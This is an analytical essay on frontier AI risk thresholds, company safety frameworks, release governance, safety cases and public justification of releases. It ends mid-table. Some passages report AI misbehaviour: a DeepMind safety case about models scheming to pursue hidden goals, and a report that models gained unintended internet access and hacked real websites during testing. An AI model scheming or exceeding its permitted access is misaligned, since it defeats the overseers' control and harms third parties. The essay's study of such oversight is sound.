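A capability threshold is defined by what a product can do, and a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm that would be too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also discuss compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to pick out models for stricter rules. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

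They recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold, then work out which capabilities would breach it and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept a rise of at most 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon with its model's help. Its analysts estimate that 20 groups a year will try, and that unrestricted use of the model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The total rise would be about 2 percentage points, or 200 times the limit, so the safeguards would have to remove 99.5% of the added risk.

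The calculation gives the company a capability to test for and a target for its safeguards, but it depends heavily on guesses. If 200 groups try instead of 20, the risk with the same safeguards is ten times the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds to help set them but not to decide releases by themselves. They expect a stated limit on risk to help a company resist motivated reasoning about how much danger is acceptable. But a company that must stay under a limit also has an incentive to produce low risk estimates.

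Capability thresholds can be hard to apply too. Anthropic treats its threshold for the automation of AI research as met if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If more computing power and better algorithms together would normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the company would need to see or expect a gain of about 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July so that AI-driven gains that only offset a slowdown elsewhere would not count. The company concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

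Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A firm that crosses a published threshold should say so where it published the threshold, because the people relying on it will look there.

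### Two risks with the same expected toll

A risk threshold also has to say how to compare rare disasters with more frequent, smaller ones. Imagine a dam that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and killing all 1,000 residents of the town below. Imagine also a laboratory that has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of leaking a virus that would kill 1,000,000 people in a country of 10 million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the same answer for both:

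- Dam: 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 expected death a year
- Laboratory: 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 expected death a year

Someone who counts only expected deaths should be indifferent between options with the same expected number of deaths. There is a serious case for this view, because every death matters equally, and a society that spends more to avert deaths in large disasters will avert fewer deaths overall.

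Someone who looks at the risk to each individual will object more strongly to the dam, because each resident of the town faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. The dam's risk is ten times the upper limit. The laboratory exposes each citizen to a risk of 1 in 10 million, assuming the virus strikes at random, which is well within the broadly acceptable range.

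Someone considering society as a whole may object more strongly to the laboratory than to the dam. A country can rebuild a town, but losing a tenth of its population could wreck the institutions the survivors depend on. Experience is also less likely to reveal an error in the laboratory's estimate. If both estimates are 100 times too low, the dam has a 1 in 10 chance of bursting each year and will probably burst within a decade. The laboratory's annual chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000, so it will almost certainly go 50 years without one.

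These disagreements are about values, so a firm cannot settle them by measuring more carefully. It can show its view by publishing several limits for different severities. Koessler and colleagues find that other industries use several limits much more often than a single figure. A company might, for example, accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people but only a 1 in 1 billion yearly chance of one that kills a million. It would then allow 100 times fewer expected deaths from the larger accident.

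The limit also needs a unit. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour, and the nuclear industry measures it per plant-year. If an AI company sets a limit for each model, its total risk can grow with every release even though each model stays within the limit.

### Who should set the acceptable level

In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable level of risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration says that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer has to show that its aircraft meets this figure and cannot choose a looser one because a rival's aircraft is nearly ready. AI companies, by contrast, choose their own thresholds and then judge whether their models meet them. European and Californian rules now require large developers to set out thresholds, but largely let the companies decide how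 strict those thresholds are.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk. Defining it means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty. An AI company's technical knowledge helps with all of these decisions but, by Lazar's argument about competence, does not entitle the company to make them. Regulators can also consult the public before they choose a figure for acceptable risk, as the US nuclear regulator did in the 1980s.

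A company that sets its own standard may also choose a weaker one than it thinks right. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. He said that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that the company might lengthen the wait.

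Aviation's approach is hard to copy now because regulators have no reliable way to check whether an AI model meets a numerical limit. They could still set the acceptable level of risk and let companies argue that they meet it. Anthropic's policy says that outside bodies should ideally judge such arguments for all relevant developers. Until a regulator sets that level, a company should present its chosen level as provisional, explain the values behind it, and ask for comments from people who would bear the risk.

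### How the company frameworks score

Few companies have gone that far. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish them. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

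| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
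| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Several companies described outcomes they wanted to prevent. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI used a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. But no company said what probability of such harm it would accept, and severity alone doesn't distinguish a likely disaster from a remote one. None described a process for choosing its tolerance, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input.

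The scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a vague document can score worse than a careless one with a detailed document. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding for a young industry. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall is a matter of choice. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced.

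### Who decides inside the firm

The companies did much better at describing how they make release decisions than at giving anyone the power to challenge those decisions. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on the first criterion. In the table, the Anthropic row is based on the company's July 2026 policy, and the other rows are based on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025.

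| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule or block the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when the case for going ahead rests heavily on comparison with other developers' risks |
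| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | No body named |
| Microsoft | Senior executives to whom the company delegates the decision | No board committee with a defined veto |
| xAI | Only a vague description | No body named |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but leadership can decide without the group and accept the remaining risk. The board may reverse leadership's decision, so OpenAI's published policy gives the veto to the board, not the safety experts.

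At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the safety framework and approves relevant development and release decisions. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision together, and the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also oversees the company, normally receive a risk report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the claim that other developers' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small. The Trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

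Google DeepMind has become less open about who makes its decisions. The second version of its framework named three internal councils, and the third, from 2025, replaced them with an unspecified "governance function". Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10% for describing its governance to the public, compared with 90% for Microsoft, 75% for OpenAI and 50% for Anthropic.

A firm should name the person or committee that decides on a release, publish what happens if its safety officer objects, and give at least one body outside the product's chain of command the power to block the release. That body should see the evidence before the release, because a veto can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

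### Changing a criterion

Firms need to be able to change their criteria to correct early mistakes. To do so legitimately, a firm should give notice before a change takes effect, explain its reasons, and publish a marked-up comparison of the old and new wording. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision replaced a threshold of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The change may have corrected a badly chosen number, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes of this kind.

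Anthropic's record is more detailed and more mixed. The company groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and it had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy. In the changelog, the company argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels and said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the entry for version 2.1 on the company's public page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) describes "minor updates" and leaves out the dropped promise. The page links to redlines for several versions, but not for that one.

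Even with a redline, a change can come too late for critics to examine it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, published with a redline in May 2025, narrowed the level 3 security standard by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections the same month. It reasoned that the dangers in question did not depend on insiders stealing the model, but critics had no time to test this reasoning before the standard took effect.

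The largest change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That commitment was still present in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In place of the old commitment, it offers regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments".

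Karnofsky defends the change because he thinks no company could secure its models against state-backed hackers without halting development in the couple of years that might remain before the old policy required it. In his view, unreachable targets lead to desperate projects or pressure to misjudge the risk, while ambitious but achievable ones get results. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with biological weapons. He also doubts that one company pausing alone would alarm anyone, because there may be a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. The policy had always allowed revision, and he wants people to judge each revision by whether it is an improvement.

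A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed his warnings that it would abandon its security targets. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects AI companies to change or get around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, but would prefer them to honour it even then.

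Karnofsky may be right that the new policy is better, and the critic may still be right that people relied on the old one, because they are partly answering different questions. The old policy allowed changes, but a right to revise does not cancel expectations that a company's own staff have encouraged. Firms can avoid this problem by labelling each criterion as a binding commitment or a target when they publish it, as Anthropic now does.

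Anthropic explained version 3.0 well but gave the public too little notice. Stelling and colleagues contrast its extensive public explanation with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Karnofsky collected private comments on previews, but everyone else first saw the policy on the day it took effect. Anthropic's rules still permit this, since they require publication only "prior to or on" the effective date. The web page has no redline for version 3.0, and a redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read. A table listing each old commitment, what replaced it and why would have served readers better.

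Anthropic already keeps a record like this for its smaller goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal to find jailbreaks more effectively, along with the target date of 1 January 2027 and the completion date of 6 October 2026. Commitments that the company weakens or abandons need such a record even more than goals it has met.

Advance notice of a change in criteria matters most when a product is already in testing. A firm can tighten a criterion immediately, since outsiders lose nothing by it. To loosen one, it should apply the old criterion to any product whose results it has begun to see, or publish the results under both versions and explain why the difference should not stop the release.

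## Writing the public reasons for a release

Outsiders can make little use of a published criterion until the firm explains how it applied that criterion to a particular product. AI companies already publish a good deal when they launch a model. In its safety framework, for example, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of testing, the results for each category of danger, the reasoning behind the release and, for more capable models, the safeguards. But a system card summarizes a much longer internal file. As Samadi (2026) points out in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, readers may learn the outcome without being able to trace how the firm reached it.

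### What the statement has to contain

An adequate statement of reasons describes the decision and its scope, the criterion used, the evidence, and how the evidence supports the conclusion. It also covers the remaining risk and who bears it, the benefits relied on, the options rejected, any internal dissent, and the finding that would reverse the decision.

A safety argument holds only for a stated use, so the firm should name the product version, who gets what kind of access and when it starts, and any related decision the statement does not cover, such as whether to allow fine-tuning. It should quote the release criterion as it was worded when testing began.

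To judge the evidence, readers need to know what the testers did, on which version, and how precise the result is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) does this well for one trial. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The ratio between the scores was 2.53, below the 2.8 threshold for stronger protections. Anthropic also disclosed that it ran the trial on Claude Opus 4 and did not repeat it on the newer Opus 4.6.

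The trial could not establish that the model fell below the threshold of 2.8. The measured ratio was 2.53, but 2.8 times the control score is 70%, which lies inside the reported margin. Anthropic did not treat the result as a pass. It applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 and to later models of similar or greater capability, and based its low estimate of the risk largely on those protections. Readers could not have learned this from the test scores alone.

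The remaining risk is the danger the firm expects to persist with its safeguards in place. Anthropic rated two of its four categories of danger "very low but not negligible". Readers can use such a phrase to rank dangers but not to compare them with a limit. The firm should also consider the combined risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers usually judge each danger separately and leave the combined risk implicit, although several low risks can add up to one that is not low. The statement should also name the groups who bear the risk, especially if they are not customers.

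A firm that justifies a release by its benefits has to say what they are and how much weight it gives them. Anthropic's February report concludes that the company's continued work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it lists include discounts for non-profit organisations, published safety research and advice to policymakers. The report assigns no weights to the benefits or the costs, and most of the benefits come from the company's existence rather than from the release of any particular model. A reader therefore cannot tell what sort of release would fail the test. Anthropic says it will have to rely more on this part of its argument if the risks rise.

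In other safety-critical industries, a maker often has to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further before release. To show this, it has to list the alternatives, such as a delay or a smaller group of users, and explain why it rejected them.

Firms will be most reluctant to publish internal dissent, but omitting it makes a contested judgement look settled. Staff who expect their objections to become public may soften them, and lawyers may discourage them from writing anything down. Publishing the number of objectors and their reasons, without names, makes both less likely.

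The firm should say which findings would make it restrict or withdraw the product, and who is looking for them. Otherwise it can present any later result as consistent with its decision.

### How a safety case organises the reasons

A safety case provides a structure for about half of this. Industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport once assured safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules gave companies no reason to examine the safety of the whole system. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), safety cases emerged as the alternative. The developer presumes at the start that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise.

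Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components and sketch one for an imaginary AI model. The entries below are illustrations and do not describe a real product.

| Component | Part of the public statement | Entry in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decision and scope; when the reasons expire | Anyone with a free account can reach the model through an API. The developer needs a new safety case once improvements exceed a buffer, which allows for a year of better prompting and tools. |
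| Objectives | Criterion | The yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million. |
| Arguments | Inference | The model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it crosses none of a list of capability limits. |
| Evidence | Evidence | Test methods, scripts and results; expert advice on where to set the limits; reports from outside testers. |

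To complete the argument, a developer has to show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why a model that stays below the framework's thresholds is safe enough. The argument's structure does not cover benefits, rejected options or dissent, so the developer has to add them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that developers maintain from when they start building a system until they retire it. A firm that writes one in the week before launch is probably defending a decision it has already made. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, which is a serious limitation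 for a technology as new as frontier AI.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that outsiders could examine premise by premise. It addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of the two. If both premises are true, Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming.

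*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review on which six people spent about four person-months. The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit but disputed its first premise. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, a single change that passed ordinary controls and caused severe harm without any stealth. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because it falls short of the $1 billion in losses they used to define severe harm. They had to supply that definition because the safety case had none. DeepMind had also claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short analogy.

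Readers of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini could not tell whether it had informed the release decision or was a research exercise, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve, but it did not list the observations that would invalidate it. DeepMind could have filled these gaps by adding a page on the safety case's scope, the criterion for release and what would reverse the decision.

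### What the European Union's code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do large-scale damage. Providers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a model report, which has to give their reasons for proceeding:

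- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' views informed the decision.

The safety margin has to allow for later improvements to the model, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that fail or that users get around. *Open Problems* finds that company frameworks often have no such margin. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that a signatory also has to describe how it intends the model to behave. Reviewers can use that description as a standard for spotting misbehaviour.

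The second item is worth copying widely because it makes a company commit in advance to what would prove it wrong. The code is less strict about the size of the risk, which a company may state as a number, a position on a grid of likelihood and impact, or a word such as "moderate". None of the three items covers rejected options or internal dissent.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this part of the code the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The full report is written for a regulator, however, and signatories publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so complying with the code does not by itself meet the publicity condition. But a company that has written the full report has done most of the work for a public version.

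### Which reasons count as relevant

Evidence about danger and benefit clearly meets the relevance condition, because buyers and outsiders can agree that it bears on the decision. Firms also find revenue, the behaviour of rivals, and national advantage attractive as reasons, but it is harder to judge whether these meet the condition.

Revenue has some merit as a public reason for a release. People pay for products that help them, so sales are some evidence of benefit, and a developer without income cannot pay for security or safety testing. Anthropic adds that only a competitive company can find out which safety practices are affordable, and so persuade other developers and legislators to adopt them. But revenue reflects what buyers gain and not what everyone else may lose. It also counts in favor of every release, since a firm always hopes to earn something, so it cannot help separate good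 releases from bad ones. Outsiders also have no share in the money, unlike the members of a health plan. A firm should therefore cite the public benefit that the revenue is supposed to fund, rather than the revenue itself. For example, "Sales will fund our safety work" becomes a relevant reason if the firm says how much it will spend on that work and later reports whether it did.

A firm that says "a rival will release it anyway" is arguing that withholding its product would change little. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the product deprives honest users of it and protects nobody. Rivals do catch up. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's September 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fully hijacked a target program in 4% of trials on a hacking test, compared with 6% for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview and none for Claude Opus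 4.6.

The claim that a rival will release a similar model is a prediction, and it can be wrong. For example, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3. Even if the prediction is right, defenders have weeks or months before the rival's release to fix the flaws that a new model finds. Releasing first may also help the rival catch up. Anthropic's February report treats the risk of speeding up the whole industry as a caveat to its low ratings, and singles out distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

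The argument also fails when everyone uses it. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and criminals can switch freely among them. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would prevent no crime, yet if all five withdrew, the crimes that depend on such models would stop. *Red Lines*, a policy report on Chinese AI, therefore recommends judging systems by what they can do and not only by how far they trail American ones. A firm can fairly use the argument if it names a rival product already available to the same people, publishes a comparison, and reports the total danger alongside the danger its own model adds. The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights.

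Unlike revenue, national advantage can benefit people who never buy the product. They would also suffer if a hostile government gained a decisive lead in AI, and America's lead may be small. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, and that Stanford's AI Index found it largely gone. Others in the article replied that test scores overstate China's progress because it still lacks computing power.

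A release justified by national advantage may endanger people in any country, and a Brazilian hospital has little reason to accept extra risk for the sake of American leadership. National security is also a judgement for governments, which can answer to voters for it. Because a country leads by having something that others lack, the argument may support building a model and giving it to the country's own defenders, but it counts against publishing the weights. It also does little to support general sale, which puts the model in foreign hands too. Supporters can reply that worldwide sales spread a country's standards and pay for its next models. A firm that relies on national advantage should cite a responsible public body that has asked for this form of release and explain why a narrower release would not be enough.

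### METR's review of Anthropic's reasons

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development (R&D) as very low. Such automation could speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined Anthropic's argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating.

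Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company and was therefore far from automating AI research. Since AI research would probably be automated before other fields, Anthropic concluded that the danger was very low in every field. The company's tests gave little support to the claim about entry-level researchers. The model came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set, and on another it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold past which the test could no longer rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

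METR found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, every one of them would have chosen it.
- Five of the 16 at first chose a different answer. Anthropic then contacted those five, and not the others, to clarify what they had meant.
- One of the five never answered the question directly, but the report stated that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.
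- The survey told staff that it was a main input to the decision about the threshold. A heading over the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
- The sample was small, and METR's earlier experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

Anthropic explained that the five staff members had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think anyone had pressed the staff hard. It considered the follow-up, the wording and the sample size minor faults, but it considered the coarse answers and the reliance on staff estimates significant because they left almost any level of risk possible.

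METR also argued that ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because research could still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and engineering while people chose the direction. The survey gave a reason to consider this possibility, since staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR distrusts such estimates, and gains in individual output may not speed up AI progress by the same amount, but the report still needed to explain why partial automation on this scale was safe. METR thought AI research would likely be an early indicator for other fields, but wanted an argument for this as well.

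METR nevertheless agreed with the rating, because its own tests supported it and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by AI models. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without weeks of uneventful public use. Uneventful use is good evidence that a decision was correct, but a firm cannot have it on the day of release, so the reasons available that day have to be sufficient without it.

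The review led to corrections. METR published its original version and an updated one, which it wrote expecting Anthropic to correct the account of the unanswered question. METR recommended a lowest answer option such as "<1% chance", neutral wording, a larger sample, and reporting on measures that change earlier, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, noted that Anthropic's next report, in August, rated automated research as a low risk but with less conviction, because the company's best tests had reached their ceiling. Anthropic also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The February rating had depended partly on those filters. A reversal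 condition is meant to secure this kind of disclosure and change of rating.

thezvi was grateful for the August report's candour but criticised its reasoning. In several places Anthropic conceded an objection and then left its conclusion unchanged. Elsewhere it took the clearest form that a danger could take, argued that this form was unlikely, and concluded that the danger was unlikely. Part of its case was that monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. thezvi replied that the company's models had gained unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, and had hacked real websites in three incidents, before a retrospective review brought this to light.

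### How many releases come with results

Outsiders could dispute these arguments only because Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published them. Most models come with much less to examine. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that researchers could match to the specific model. Only nine, or 1.1%, had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. It also found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

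The method tends to push these percentages down. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the total includes 116 research models, and that a result for a flagship model did not count for its other sizes and versions. Companies also name and divide their models differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank them for safety. A missing result also does not prove that a company ran no test. Even so, the nine are the only releases in the count with a safety result that an outsider could have examined by release day.

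SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent count for American companies, so these figures don't show how much better they do. Partial evidence suggests that disclosure varies between companies as well as between countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some of their major launches. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found a substantial gap between those three and a group that included the American companies xAI and Meta as well as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Members of the second group still had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, France's Mistral and the American companies Midjourney and xAI did not disclose risk thresholds.

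SemiAnalysis gave no credit for general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. DeepSeek, for example, describes its safety evaluations and internal risk management in a public document, but readers cannot link that description to results for a specific model.

### Turning a vague sentence into a checkable claim

If a firm writes that "testing found no significant risk," readers cannot tell what the testers were looking for, how much danger they would have called significant, or whether they could have detected that much. "Significant" is especially ambiguous because in statistics a difference is significant if chance is unlikely to explain it, whether or not it is large enough to matter.

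The numbers in this example are invented. A developer worries that its model could help untrained people break into computer networks. Before testing, it publishes a limit of 5 percentage points on how much the model may raise their success rate. It recruits 200 volunteers and gives the model to half of them. Six of the 100 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 100 without it. The 2-point difference is not statistically significant, so the developer could write its vague sentence in good faith. But in a trial this small, the uncertainty is about 6 points either way, so the true effect could be a rise of 8 points, which is above the limit.

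With 2,000 volunteers and the same success rates, the uncertainty shrinks to about 1.9 points. The rise now lies between 0.1 and 3.9 points. It has become statistically significant, and it is also below the limit. The developer can write:

> We gave 2,000 volunteers with no security training two days to break into a copy of a small company's network. Half could use our model with its safeguards on, and half had only the tools available in January 2025. The success rate was 6% with the model and 4% without it. We estimate that the model raises the success rate by between 0.1 and 3.9 percentage points, which is below the 5-point limit we published before testing.

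A reader can check the arithmetic and the date of the limit, and another laboratory can repeat the trial. The rest of this invented statement might read as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and scope | Chat and API access for all registered customers from 1 March; no fine-tuning and no published weights |
| Remaining risk and who bears it | Up to 3.9 more successful break-ins per 100 attempts by untrained attackers, mostly against small organisations that are not our customers |
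| Benefits relied on | In a pilot, 40 customers repaired security flaws in a median of 3 days instead of 9 |
| Option rejected | Access for verified security teams only, because 30 of the 40 pilot customers have nobody who would qualify |
| Internal dissent | Two of 11 reviewers wanted a delay, because real attackers have longer than two days |
| What would reverse the decision | A two-week trial, due by 1 June, gives an upper estimate above 5 points; or a jailbreak stays unrepaired for 7 days. In either case we will limit access to verified security teams. |

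The two dissenters have found the weakest assumption in the argument, that volunteers with two days are a fair substitute for criminals with more time. The developer responds by planning a two-week trial and promising what it will do if the dissenters are right. Someone who still thinks the release is premature can object to that plan, for instance by arguing that the trial should come before 1 March.

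## Handling trade secrets in a public justification

A developer can publish how well its model's safeguards held up against test attacks without revealing much. The other records behind its release decision are harder to publish because they may describe how the company trained the model, quote a prompt that defeats the safeguards, or record a senior manager's mistake. Companies tend to call all of this "commercially sensitive", but the reasons for withholding each item differ, and some are bad.

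### What the law counts as a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business, scientific and technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's trade secrets directive, from the same year, sets nearly the same test. A developer's training methods would normally qualify, and so might its list of failed experiments, since a rival who read the list could avoid repeating them. A test score that any customer could reproduce through the API would not qualify.

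Trade secret protection is narrower than companies sometimes imply. An owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it, but not a rival who discovers it independently or by taking apart a lawfully bought product. Trade secret status also does not exempt a company from laws that require disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered a pesticide law that let the regulator publish health and safety data from companies seeking approval. The Court accepted that such data could be a company's property, but held that a company that submitted data knowing those terms, in return for the right to sell its product, could not claim that the government had taken its property.

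Trade secret law does not stop an owner from publishing its own secret, so a firm that chooses to withhold one from a public justification owes the people at risk a reason.

### Four grounds for withholding

Companies run together four grounds for secrecy, three of which can be good ones.

| Ground | Can it justify secrecy? | What the firm has to show | What it still has to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
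| Commercial value | Yes, within limits | A rival could use this detail and cannot already get it | The test results and the size of the danger |
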